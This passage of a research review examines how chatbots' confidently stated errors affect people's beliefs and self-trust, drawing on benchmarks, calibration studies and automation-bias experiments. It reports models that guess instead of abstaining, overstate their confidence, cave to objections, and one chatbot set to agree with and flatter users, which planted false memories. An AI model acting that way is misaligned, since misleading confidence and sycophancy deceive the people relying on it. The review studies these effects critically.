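This shows that the grading rewards guessing, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing the grading causes. Measuring that would require training two otherwise identical models under different grading. Most of these researchers work at OpenAI, and a developer can reward its own models for declining to answer, regardless of what the leaderboards count, as the second row of the table suggests.

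Grading also does more to explain why a model guesses than why it sounds confident. After pretraining, developers often train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so this training rewards a model for sounding sure.

### How much a model's confidence is worth

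*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 after telling them how they would be scored. In one version, declining to answer earned 75% of the credit for a right answer, so a model should have answered only when it was more than 75% likely to be right. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all answered too often, and each would have scored higher by declining every question.

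Newer models vary a great deal in how often they answer wrongly. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark that subtracts wrong answers from right ones and counts refusals as zero. The questions are difficult, and models must answer them without searching (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). In the autumn 2026 results in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong and left about 10% unanswered or half-answered. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and its other published figures imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong.

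When Carbon gave an answer, it was right about 93% of the time, compared with about 76% for Fable 5.1, so the fact that Carbon answered gave users much better evidence that the answer was right. The benchmark's lowest "hallucination rate", 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, means that Argon gave a wrong answer to 4% of the questions it failed to get right, not to 4% of all questions. The benchmark doesn't record how firmly a model worded its wrong answers.

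People can ask a chatbot how sure it is, but its stated confidence may not match its accuracy. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) compared the confidence of chatbots and people on several tasks. When predicting American football results, people expected to get 58.7% right and got 60.6%. ChatGPT was very well calibrated, with an estimate of 67.1% and a score of 66.4%. Google's Bard had an estimate of 65.7% but a score of 56.7%.

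The chatbots did worse at judging their own performance afterwards. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel's Carnegie Mellon University article about the research, reports that people usually lowered their estimates after a task, while the chatbots tended to raise theirs. In a drawing game, Google's Gemini (Bard's successor) identified fewer than one of 20 sketches on average. It had predicted about 10, and afterwards estimated that it had got 14. These were free chatbots from 2023 to 2025, and ChatGPT did the football task only nine times, so the figures are weak evidence about current models.

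A model can also state high confidence in nearly all its answers, right or wrong. *Performance of the Large Language Models* tested several models on 237 questions from China's nursing licence exam. Gemini 2.0 Pro rated its confidence at 8 or more out of 10 for 204 of its 205 right answers and 30 of its 32 wrong ones. A high rating should therefore have raised a user's estimate of the chance that an answer was right only from 86.5% to 87.2%.

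A language model generates text by assigning probabilities to possible next words. Researchers can read these probabilities, but ordinary users see only the words. The probabilities can be a better guide to whether an answer is right than the confidence the model states. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, every model's stated confidence was above 80% whether its answer was right or wrong, but the internal probabilities were more often high for right answers than for wrong ones.

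AI models also make errors that nearly anyone can check. A typical question in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of single questions correctly, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to get all four questions in a related set right. A person who has counted the mugs has good reason to keep her answer, but if the model disagrees, she may count again because it is so good at other tasks.

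### When someone contradicts a model

Many users test an answer they doubt by objecting to it, and chatbots sometimes insist and sometimes give in. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied both reactions. They asked a small Google model, Gemma 3 12B, which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. They then told it that a second language model, with a stated accuracy, had chosen the other option, though no second model existed. For some questions, they also hid Gemma's first answer from it.

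Gemma switched answers 85% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 39% of the time when it was visible. Showing Gemma its own answer also raised its confidence when it received no advice.

But Gemma lost too much confidence when an advisor disagreed with it. Suppose a model is 75% sure of its answer and an advisor with 70% accuracy disagrees. By the same reasoning as in the formula for disagreements, the model's confidence should fall to about 56%, so it should keep its answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.6 times as far as it should have. A fall that large would take the model in this example to about 27%, and it would switch. GPT-4o also showed both tendencies.

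A chatbot can normally see its earlier answers, which should make it more likely to stand by them, while a user's objection makes it more likely to give way. Training on ratings may also encourage it to give way, since *The System Hallucination Scale* cites evidence that raters prefer answers that agree with them. Kumaran and colleagues used advice from another model rather than objections from a user, so their percentages may not apply to conversations with users. Still, a user who objects learns little about who was right from whether the chatbot apologises or stands firm.

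The form of the question also affects how often models err. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked six smaller models about concepts that don't exist. When asked what such a concept meant, they made something up 33.4% of the time, but when asked whether it existed, they were wrong only 16.2% of the time. The rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. The models that declined to answer most often also tended to decline when the concept was real.

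Chatbots can be confusingly wrong about recent events. A model's training documents stop at some date, and it has no information about anything later unless it searches the web. If a user mentions last week's election result, it may reply that no such election has taken place. This denial isn't evidence, because the documents would contain no record of the election whether or not it happened. But a user who doesn't know about the cut-off date may think that a system with so much information would have a record of any real election.

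Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* documents a milder version of this. The British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in policy. A chatbot could therefore state an old rule as fact to someone who had read about the new one. Full Fact did not test whether anyone believed the answers.

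### Hearing confidence as knowledge

People often can't check what a speaker tells them, so they assume that someone who sounds sure knows more. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic. It works reasonably well between people, who are usually surer when they are more likely to be right.

The best evidence that people treat a chatbot's confidence as a sign of accuracy comes from Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Participants saw a model's answers to exam and trivia questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. In the second experiment, the researchers had the model begin with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Each step down in confidence clearly lowered people's estimates for all three models.

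Longer answers also raised the estimates, although they didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People tend to treat fluency, the ease with which they take something in, as a sign of truth. These experiments come closest to testing that effect when they vary length, but the test is weak because a long answer may convince people by reading smoothly or by seeming to contain reasons, and the experiment can't separate the two.

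*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) measured how often people followed an AI's wrong advice. They followed it 28% of the time when the AI's stated confidence matched its accuracy, and 41% of the time when the AI overstated its confidence. People with the overconfident AI also gained less from using it, and most of them thought its stated confidence was about right.

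The heuristic has limits. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people resisted a confident AI when it accused someone.

An AI system can also seem confident without using confident words. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, had people watch another person and a machine pick which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. Both had the same accuracy and response times, and neither spoke, but participants judged the machine to be more confident. They did the same for general knowledge questions and, to a lesser degree, for recognising emotions.

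Quick answers also made people and machines seem more confident, according to an interview with Colombatto in HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap*. That probably helps chatbots seem confident, because they can produce a fluent reply to a hard question in seconds.

In their last experiment, Colombatto and Fleming manipulated what participants believed about each agent's ability, and concluded that such beliefs produce the extra confidence people see in machines. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a survey experiment on national security decisions, about 46% of people agreed that AI was on balance more accurate than humans. The students in Skitka's flight simulator underestimated their automated aid but still followed its wrong instructions. Believing that a machine is better than they are at certain things, which is often true, seems to be enough to make people defer to it, even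 if they don't think it is infallible.

There is good evidence that confident wording makes a chatbot's answer more believable, but much less evidence that it causes people to drop a correct answer they already hold. Participants in Colombatto and Fleming's experiments judged how sure an agent was, not whether it was right. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, people rated answers without first giving their own.

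### What the model's probabilities show and users can't see

Steyvers and colleagues also compared people's estimates of how likely the answers were to be right with the models' internal probabilities, and they call the difference in calibration the calibration gap. On the exam questions, people shown ordinary explanations greatly overestimated how often the answers were right, while the internal probabilities were much closer to the truth.

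Part of this gap comes from how the researchers chose the questions. They picked questions from across the range of model confidence, including many on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone used to better answers would have overestimated the models' accuracy without being especially gullible.

That doesn't explain why people's estimates were also worse than the models' internal probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, the models' probabilities were higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time, while people's estimates were higher for it only 59% or 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The explanations therefore gave people very little help with what they most needed, which was knowing when to be suspicious.

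The participants mostly lacked specialist knowledge, and the models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) are old. A newer model that declines to answer when it is unsure would give users some information about its uncertainty.

### Saving effort

Checking an answer takes much more effort than accepting it. This explains a lot of what happened in the calculator and cockpit cases, where people could have found the error but didn't look. It also fits the finding that people rejected more wrong advice when Shaw and Nave gave them money and feedback, though the feedback may have caused most of the increase.

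Saving effort is a weaker explanation when someone has already answered, because she has done the thinking and keeping her answer takes no more work. The students who talked about the bathtub spent up to five minutes arguing before many of them switched. Some may have conceded to end the conversation, but people trying to save effort would be unlikely to argue at all. The wish to save effort probably does more to stop people from forming a belief than to make them abandon one.

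### False memories

A person can also lose a correct belief without noticing if a false detail enters their memory. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 200 people watched a silent security video of an armed robbery. Three of the four groups then answered 25 questions about it, five of which contained a false detail. One question was whether there was a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot.

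One group answered in a written survey, and another answered a chatbot that read from a script. A third group talked to a chatbot that ran on a language model, which the researchers had instructed to agree with every answer and reinforce it. If someone accepted the car, the chatbot told her she was correct, added that the camera had probably filmed the vehicle, and praised her attention to detail. The fourth group got no misleading questions. Everyone then took a memory test, and took it again a week later. The figures show how many of the five false details people remembered as real:

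| Group | Straight afterwards | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Language-model chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The 36.4% that Chan and colleagues report is a share of answers, though they sometimes describe it as a share of users. The scripted chatbot did not produce significantly more false memories than the survey, so talking to a machine didn't explain the effect, but the agreement and praise probably did. A week later, all the false memories remained, but the gap with people who had seen no misleading questions had shrunk from about 26 points to 16 because those people had begun to make more mistakes.

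Some participants may never have noticed how the robbers arrived, in which case the chatbot filled a gap in their memory rather than displacing a correct belief. The chatbot also never contradicted anyone. It introduced a falsehood and then flattered people for accepting it, which is quite different from arguing with them about melting ice. An everyday chatbot that tends to agree with users could do something similar by accident if a user's question contained a mistake. Chan and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a social robot gave people wrong information before a memory test. People incorporated 77% of the false words into their memories, and the robot influenced them about as much as a human did.

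People who had talked to the language-model chatbot were about twice as confident in their false memories as those who had seen no misleading questions. Their confidence in their true memories was no different from other participants', either that day or a week later.

A person with a false memory trusts a recollection that is wrong, which is almost the reverse of memory distrust, a condition that the psychologist Gísli Gudjonsson and the psychiatrist James MacKeith described in the 1980s. Someone with memory distrust doubts her own recollections so deeply that she relies on what other people tell her happened, even though her memory may be correct. Psychologists have used the idea to explain why some innocent suspects come to believe, during police questioning, that they committed a crime they can't remember.

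Memory distrust would be the most direct way for confident errors to reduce self-trust. It could develop in someone whom a chatbot repeatedly and wrongly corrects about things she saw or typed. But the people in the robbery experiment showed no sign of it, and a single conversation of 10 to 20 minutes would be unlikely to produce it.

### Are people just deferring to a source that is usually right?

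A simpler explanation for much of this effect is that chatbots are usually right. A person may sensibly accept nearly all of their answers, regardless of tone or fluency, and so give up a few correct beliefs of her own.

Steyvers and colleagues found evidence that deferring to the model can be reasonable. On the exam questions, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions, so they would have done slightly better by always agreeing with it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* also supports this view. People who trusted AI more than average were much more likely to switch answers when the researchers described the system as extensively tested, which is a sensible response to that information.

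But people responded to the length of an answer and followed an AI more when it overstated its confidence. Someone who cared only about reliability would have no reason to do either. The most charitable explanation is that people treat a confident tone as evidence of reliability because it usually is when a person is speaking. On that view, the confidence heuristic is how people decide when to defer, rather than a competing explanation to deference, and it misleads them because a model's tone is a poor guide to its accuracy.

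*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck that is harder to explain as sensible deference. People relied too much on advice when they knew it came from an AI, even when it conflicted with the information in front of them or with their own interests.

Jones and colleagues' third experiment is also difficult to explain by reputation alone. Students switched far more often after a conversation than after a one-line message that gave only the wrong answer. If they had been deferring to a reliable source, the one-line message should have worked about as well. Many of those who switched had probably been given an argument they couldn't find a flaw in, and believed the chatbot had taught them some physics.

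## Do people end up trusting themselves less, and does it last?

Researchers don't seem to have followed people long enough after a chatbot's confident errors to find out whether they came to rely less on their own judgment. The closest experiments took place in single sessions, and in most of them people's confidence went up. Someone who thinks a chatbot has just taught her some physics has little reason to feel less capable, and may even feel cleverer. The studies that ran for weeks or months mostly measured skill, which people can lose without trusting themselves any less.

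### Borrowing a machine's confidence

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, tested whether people's confidence moves toward the confidence an AI system states. They showed 270 people in the United States profiles of real workers (age, education, occupation and five other facts) and asked whether each worker earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants used a slider to record their answer and their confidence in it, from 51% to 100%. They judged 40 profiles alone, then 40 with an AI system that stated its confidence in each prediction, then another 40 alone.

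The AI was right 80% of the time and stated an average confidence of 80.4%, so it was well calibrated. Participants were right about 64% of the time without its help. They always answered before seeing the AI's answer, and the researchers tracked their confidence in that initial answer. So the results don't simply come from people adopting the AI's answer and then feeling sure of it.

While people worked with the AI, the gap between their average confidence and the AI's, which was 80.4%, narrowed by about 0.4 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people differ). When they went back to working alone, the gap was still about 0.3 of a standard deviation narrower than at the start. There was no detectable difference between participants who took the AI's advice, those whose answer was overruled if the AI was more confident, and those who only watched the AI decide.

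However, Li and colleagues followed the effect for only minutes. The whole experiment took about half an hour, and the final stage used the same kind of question. They showed that the shift can persist once the AI is no longer present, but they didn't test whether it would last until the next day.

Half of the participants learned after every question whether they had been right. Their confidence moved less towards the AI's, and once they were working without the AI again, it was not significantly closer to the AI's than at the start. Participants who didn't get this feedback kept most of the shift, probably because people who can't see how often they are right have more need to base their confidence on the AI's.

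Some people's confidence moved towards the AI's, falling if they started out more confident than it was and rising if they started out less confident. In this experiment, the movement was mostly upward. During the stage with the AI, 245 of the 270 participants were less confident than it was. Of those, 201 were already overconfident, so moving towards the AI's confidence made their calibration worse. The other 25 participants were more confident than the AI and were all overconfident, so moving towards its confidence would have improved their calibration.

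The experiment shows that confidence can move, but it couldn't have detected a skilled person losing confidence she deserved. The worrying case would be someone who is right 95% of the time and feels 90% sure, but drifts down towards 80% because the AI's stated confidence is 80%. Nobody was in that position in either of the later stages.

The study also had no group that worked without AI. Confidence may rise with practice, which would have narrowed the gap for most people, and unusually high ratings tend to fall back towards the average anyway. A stronger test would give some people an AI that stated 60% confidence and measure whether their own confidence fell.

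If the effect is real, a chatbot that always sounds certain should make people more confident in themselves, even when the chatbot is wrong, while one that hedges constantly would be more likely to make them doubt themselves. This is roughly the opposite of the worry that confident errors make people trust themselves less.

### Taking the blame for a machine's mistakes

The best experimental evidence for that worry comes from chess. In *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) gave 100 people 30 chess puzzles and an AI that suggested moves. For some participants the AI was right 80% of the time at first and 20% later, and for the others it started badly and improved. According to the team's *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (2022), each person chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion,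 chose a final move, learned how good it was, and then rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI.

People became less confident in themselves when the AI did badly, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*. Their self-confidence, not their confidence in the AI, determined whether they accepted its suggestions. Chong and colleagues conclude that people often blamed themselves for the AI's failures and so entered a "vicious cycle" of relying on a poor adviser.

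To see how the cycle could work, suppose a chess player finds a good move on half of the puzzles she solves by herself, and takes an AI's suggestion on half of all puzzles regardless of what it is. If the AI is right 80% of the time, 65% of her final moves are good. If the AI's accuracy drops to 20%, only 35% are good, although her own skill hasn't changed. She sees from feedback on her final moves that she is doing badly. If she concludes that she is poor at chess and starts taking the AI's suggestion on 80% of the puzzles, her success rate falls to 26%, which seems to confirm her low opinion of herself.

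She is partly right to blame herself, because deciding when to take a suggestion was her job and she took bad ones. But the results are no reason to think less of the moves she chose alone. She can't easily see this, because the feedback covers only the final move. If she drops a good move for a bad suggestion, she doesn't find out that hers was good.

This may explain why feedback seems to protect people in one experiment and harm them in the other. In the income experiment, when the AI acted as an adviser, people got separate feedback on their first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer, so they could tell whose mistake it was. The chess players got one verdict on a joint decision, which put them in a similar position to the sub-postmasters, who saw a shortfall but not the bug that caused it.

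Self-blame doesn't explain everything the researchers found. In another of their experiments, people designed a truss (a frame of struts, as in a bridge) with an AI's help. Their self-confidence fell when the AI's accuracy changed, even when it improved. A more accurate AI should have left them with fewer failures to blame themselves for, so perhaps a sudden change in an adviser's behavior is unsettling in itself.

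The chess experiment also differs a lot from everyday chatbot use. Its adviser was wrong 80% of the time, much more often than a current chatbot is on most questions, and it suggested moves without giving reasons. People rated themselves straight after each puzzle, so the ratings only show that confidence in one activity fell during one session. Still, low confidence seems to make people easier to mislead. *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration* describes underconfidence as a known cause of automation bias. If self-trust did fall lastingly, people could therefore defer more to AI in ordinary use too, and come to trust themselves even less.

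### When confidence goes up instead

Confidence also rose sharply with AI advice in the experiments by Shaw and Nave and by Marcoccia and colleagues, but many of the answers people felt sure of were the AI's. A better test would ask people to rate themselves, as Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) did in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*. Their participants planned four events, including a camping trip and a dinner party, and rated their confidence in planning each one from 1 to 7, both before and after planning it.

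In the first of the two preregistered experiments (the researchers had published their study design in advance), 200 people could ask for a plan written by GPT-4 or manage without it. They asked for it 81% of the time, more often when they were less sure of themselves. Those who turned it down gained the most confidence in themselves. But they chose to turn it down, so they may already have differed from the others in many ways.

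In the second experiment, with 300 people, the researchers randomly chose who would see advice, and showed it only for the second and third events. After planning, the two groups were equally confident on average, but confidence afterwards followed confidence beforehand less closely among people who saw advice. Someone who started one standard deviation above or below average would be expected to finish on the same side, 0.79 standard deviations from average without advice and 0.68 with it. So the advice seems to have made unsure people a little surer and sure people a little less sure. That is a weaker result than the researchers' conclusion that seeing the advice "causally boosts" people's confidence in themselves, and it is closer to what Li and colleagues found.

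Even that small difference didn't carry over to the fourth event, which everyone planned alone. People who had seen advice on the previous two events were no more or less confident than the rest. Two pieces of advice may be too few to change how people see themselves. The advice left out some important steps but wasn't written to contain false statements, and nobody told participants what was missing. The experiment therefore can't show how people react to finding out that a chatbot misled them.

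In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, Ren (2026) gave 342 students at a Chinese university 24 questions on logic, data and the credibility of claims, and told students when they were wrong. Each student gave an initial answer, and two thirds then discussed the question with GPT-5.4, which was right about 67% of the time, before giving a final answer. Confidence rose by 8.9 points on a 100-point scale among students who simply talked to the chatbot, compared with 1.5 points among those who worked alone.

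After each question, the students learned whether their final answer was correct and rated how much the outcome was due to their ability, their effort, the AI's advice or the difficulty of the task. Those who had talked to the chatbot tended to credit themselves when they were right and to blame the AI or the question when they were wrong. This tendency was weaker among students who had to answer three short questions about their reasoning before finalising their answer. It is nearly the reverse of the self-blame in the chess experiment, and it would protect a person's self-trust, perhaps more than it should. But blaming the AI is partly fair when a student had the right answer and dropped it after bad advice.

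Ren asked students directly about blame, while the chess researchers seem to have inferred it from confidence ratings. Also, unlike the other AI system, GPT-5.4 explained its answers and didn't suddenly become worse. Either difference could explain the opposite results.

Ren also reports that students underestimated how much the chatbot had shaped their answers. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Ren compared how much students felt they had relied on the chatbot with how often their answers matched it, after converting both measures to standard scores across the two chatbot groups. Standard scores always average zero, so the comparison can show that one group underestimated its reliance more than the other, but not that students in general underestimated it.

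A bigger problem is that the published figures can't all be right. The paper reports that students who simply talked to the chatbot matched its answer on 59% of all questions and on 62% of those it got wrong. Since the chatbot was right about two thirds of the time, these students could have answered at most about 51% of the questions correctly, but the paper reports 72%. The rise in confidence doesn't depend on this calculation, but the findings about reliance need checking before anyone uses them.

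Other research points towards overconfidence. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues in which people solved logic problems of the kind used in American law school admissions. In the first, access to a language model raised scores by about 3 points, but people overestimated their scores by about 4 points. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review, cites work by Kollerup and colleagues on chatbots that encourage people to reflect on their health. Users felt more capable, overestimated their ability to diagnose themselves and put off seeing a doctor. The same review warns that AI can also weaken people's trust in themselves.

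Most people also start out overconfident. In *Beyond Awareness*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 128 people predict incomes without AI, and classed 90.6% as overconfident and one person (0.8%) as underconfident. In a group like that, an AI that lowered people's confidence somewhat would usually improve their calibration.

### What changes over weeks and months

People presumably take longer than an afternoon to lose trust in their own judgment. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for four weeks, with sessions at the beginning, middle and end. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline and a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed those items with a chatbot built on GPT-4o that could search the web, and afterward judged new items alone.

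The discussions raised people's accuracy on the items they discussed by about 21 percentage points. But their accuracy on new items, which they judged straight after the discussions, was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session. Almost all of the drop came from people accepting more fake items as real.

This decline is measured from how people did just after their first conversations with the chatbot. MIT News, in *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, wrongly describes it as a decline from before the study started. Scores at the start of each session, before any AI help, are a fairer test of lasting skill. Those scores fell by 6.8 points over the four weeks, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so lasting skill may not have declined at all. Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or tiredness explains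 at least part of the larger decline, and that people partly recovered between sessions.

The study had no group that did the same task without a chatbot, so how much the AI contributed is hard to tell. Participants may have grown bored by the third session. The researchers had also removed every news item that their system misjudged in testing, so participants saw few or no confident errors. If the chatbot did reduce their skill, it did so while giving mostly accurate answers.

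About a quarter of the participants reportedly felt they were improving while their performance declined. This figure comes from 18 people whose written comments moved from scepticism to saying that the AI had taught them something. The decline is an average for all participants, so it doesn't show that these 18 got worse. The researchers also seem to have sorted the comments unreliably. They quote one participant, who wrote of being "fairly passive" while the chatbot checked the stories, as an example of both reasserting independence and becoming dependent.

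The study gives only weak evidence for a claim that has attracted a lot of attention, that chatbots which ask questions are better for people than chatbots which tell them the answer. Danry told MIT News that chatbots that "tell" are "more likely to foster reliance". When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people did slightly worse on fake items during the conversation and better on new fake items afterwards. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to get questions. They used an AI model to label 21 kinds of conversational move and looked for correlations with accuracy. The correlation between guiding questions and later unaided accuracy was 0.29, only just statistically significant, and with so many comparisons one or two such results would turn up by chance.

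Guiding questions also correlated more strongly, at 0.46, with how well people did in each session before talking to the chatbot. Questions can't have improved judgments that people made before their first conversation. The chatbot was instructed to support correct judgments and argue against wrong ones, so it may have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task. This study is therefore weak evidence that asking is better than telling, though that may well be true.

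The result most relevant to self-trust is that people did worse on fake items after the chatbot asked how confident they were, with a correlation of −0.42. Rani and colleagues think that repeated challenges may weaken people's trust in their own judgment. This is a guess based on the same kind of correlation, and their outcome was accuracy rather than confidence.

Doctors may have lost skill too. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* reports on a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in Poland, which compared bowel examinations that doctors did without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The share of patients in whom they found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.1%. Missing an adenoma is more serious than misjudging a headline. But the study can't rule out other causes for the drop, such as a change in patients, and *Learning and deskilling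 effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that there is still little evidence on whether doctors lose or gain skill from these systems.

Like the researchers who tested drivers' spatial memory, these researchers measured an ability, so none of this shows that the doctors had begun to doubt themselves.

### Workers' accounts and real conversations

Surveys can reach people who have used AI for months, but they usually can't show cause and effect. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. People who trusted the AI more reported less critical thinking, while people with more confidence in their own abilities reported more of it.

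The survey results could mean that AI first weakens people's confidence and then their thinking, but they fit other explanations just as well. Someone who knows her job thoroughly will be confident and will also spot more to criticise in a chatbot's draft. Lee and colleagues asked how much effort people thought they had put in, which isn't the same as how well they checked. As Colombatto and colleagues point out, everyone in the survey already used generative AI at least weekly, so it can't show what these workers were like before they started.

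In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million of people's conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs that a conversation could distort someone's picture of reality, their values or their actions. They found severe cases in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The rate was higher in conversations about relationships and other personal matters, and the problem became more common over the period they examined. Some users had Claude write entire personal messages and seem to have sent them word for word.

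Fewer than one in a thousand conversations is a low rate, but with enough users it still amounts to many people. The researchers measured the potential for harm, not whether harm occurred. Someone who asks a chatbot what to write to her partner may have stopped trusting her own judgment, or she may be busy or know that she writes badly. A transcript rarely shows which, and it can't show how she would have managed without the chatbot.

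Users rated these conversations higher than others, so satisfaction is a poor way to detect when people are letting an AI judge for them. They may enjoy the experience and feel more certain as a result.

### Telling lost skill from lost self-trust

People can be confident in an answer they reached with a chatbot and still distrust their own judgment without it, just as someone can be certain of a sum done on a calculator but doubt her own arithmetic. Most of the experiments in which confidence rose couldn't have detected this, because they asked people how sure they felt while the AI was helping or just after it had helped.

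Suppose three people were right about 70% of the time in some subject, and felt about 70% sure of their answers, before they ever used a chatbot. A year later, a researcher tests them again.

| What has happened | Right when alone | Confidence when alone | Confidence with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost self-trust but kept the skill | 70% | 50% | 90% |
| Lost the skill and noticed | 50% | 50% | 90% |
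| Lost the skill without noticing | 50% | 70% | 90% |

If a study asked only how confident people feel when using the chatbot, all three would look the same. Testing only unaided accuracy, as in the colonoscopy study, would distinguish the person who kept her skill from the other two, but she would look unharmed. Asking only about unaided confidence would not distinguish her from the person who has noticed a real decline in skill. Researchers need to measure both accuracy and confidence without the chatbot, at the beginning as well as later.

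It also matters whether people are asked about their confidence in a particular answer or for a global judgment of themselves, such as how good a driver they are. Cau and Spano draw this distinction, and self-trust is closer to the second. In their experiment with 159 people, those who answered first and then saw an AI's advice judged themselves more favourably overall than those who had no AI. But they had the AI's help at the time, and their results improved largely because they agreed with it.

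To find out whether confident errors make people trust themselves less, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different chatbots for several weeks. One group could use a chatbot that states its mistakes confidently, another could use one that is wrong equally often but sounds unsure when it is likely to be wrong, and a third could use none. If only the first group lost confidence in their unaided answers, and those answers remained as accurate as before, the confident tone would be the likely cause. If both chatbot groups lost confidence, the cause would more likely be the errors themselves or the habit of asking a chatbot.

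Confidence ratings alone might not be enough, since asking for them can change how people behave, as Marcoccia and colleagues suspected. Researchers could instead pay people a small amount for each correct answer and let them spend part of it to check an answer before submitting it. Someone who has lost trust in her own judgment should pay to check correct answers more often than an equally accurate person who hasn't been using a chatbot.

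## Are tired or overloaded users more easily misled?

The evidence that tired or overloaded users are more easily misled is mixed. Checking a machine's answer takes effort, so we might expect people with little energy to check less and accept more wrong answers. But in one of the few experiments that tested this directly, people who had been awake all night were harder to mislead.

"Tired" and "overloaded" cover several conditions. A person who has missed a night's sleep is sleepy but may have only one thing to do. Someone who slept well may still struggle to concentrate after eight hours of hard mental work. A person who reads a chatbot's reply while answering the phone has divided attention, and one who has thirty seconds to decide is under time pressure, but neither is necessarily tired. A result for one of these conditions may not apply to the others.

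### A night without sleep

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011) had 32 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system. When something broke, an alarm went off and an automated aid named the fault. The students could check the diagnosis by opening gauges and graphs, and the researchers had warned them to do so because the aid was reliable but not perfect. As side tasks, the students also logged carbon dioxide readings every minute and clicked on an icon whenever it appeared.

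Each student did one session in the daytime and another from 4 am to 8 am, after more than 20 hours awake. They checked more at night, opening 97% of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis, compared with 92% by day. They also took about three seconds longer before ordering a repair.

The aid was right every time until late in the second session, when it gave a single wrong diagnosis. Seven of the 16 students whose second session was during the day followed it, compared with only one of the 16 who had been up all night.

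Reichenbach and colleagues suggest that sleepy people compensate by putting more effort into their main task at the expense of less important ones. The students did find the night session more effortful, and they were slower to click on the icon. Checking may also have helped them stay awake. The researchers' other suggestion, that sleep loss makes people less willing to take risks, is more doubtful. The review *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making* describes a study in which people who were short of sleep by choice made riskier decisions than normal sleepers.

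This evidence is limited to one wrong diagnosis and 32 students. The researchers also think the extra checking may depend on having a fairly light workload, as these students did. Because the aid named each fault as soon as the alarm went off, the students who followed the wrong diagnosis probably had no correct diagnosis of their own to give up. They had opened only about 62% of the readings they needed, while the daytime students who caught the error had opened all of them.

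A more recent experiment used people who do this kind of work for a living. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, kept 36 American military personnel awake for about 24 hours. The operators searched sonar images of the sea floor for objects that might be threats, while software circled possible targets. Some circles were wrong, and the operators had to accept or reject each one. Each operator did one rested session with these cues, at 7 am or 6 pm, and two more during the night and the next morning.

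| With automated cues | Rested | After midnight | Next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 79% | 81% | 78% |
| Wrong cues accepted | 27% | 21% | 23% |
| Match between confidence and accuracy (0.5 = none, 1 = perfect) | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Trust in the cues (1 to 7) | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Minutes taken | 103 | 84 | 73 |

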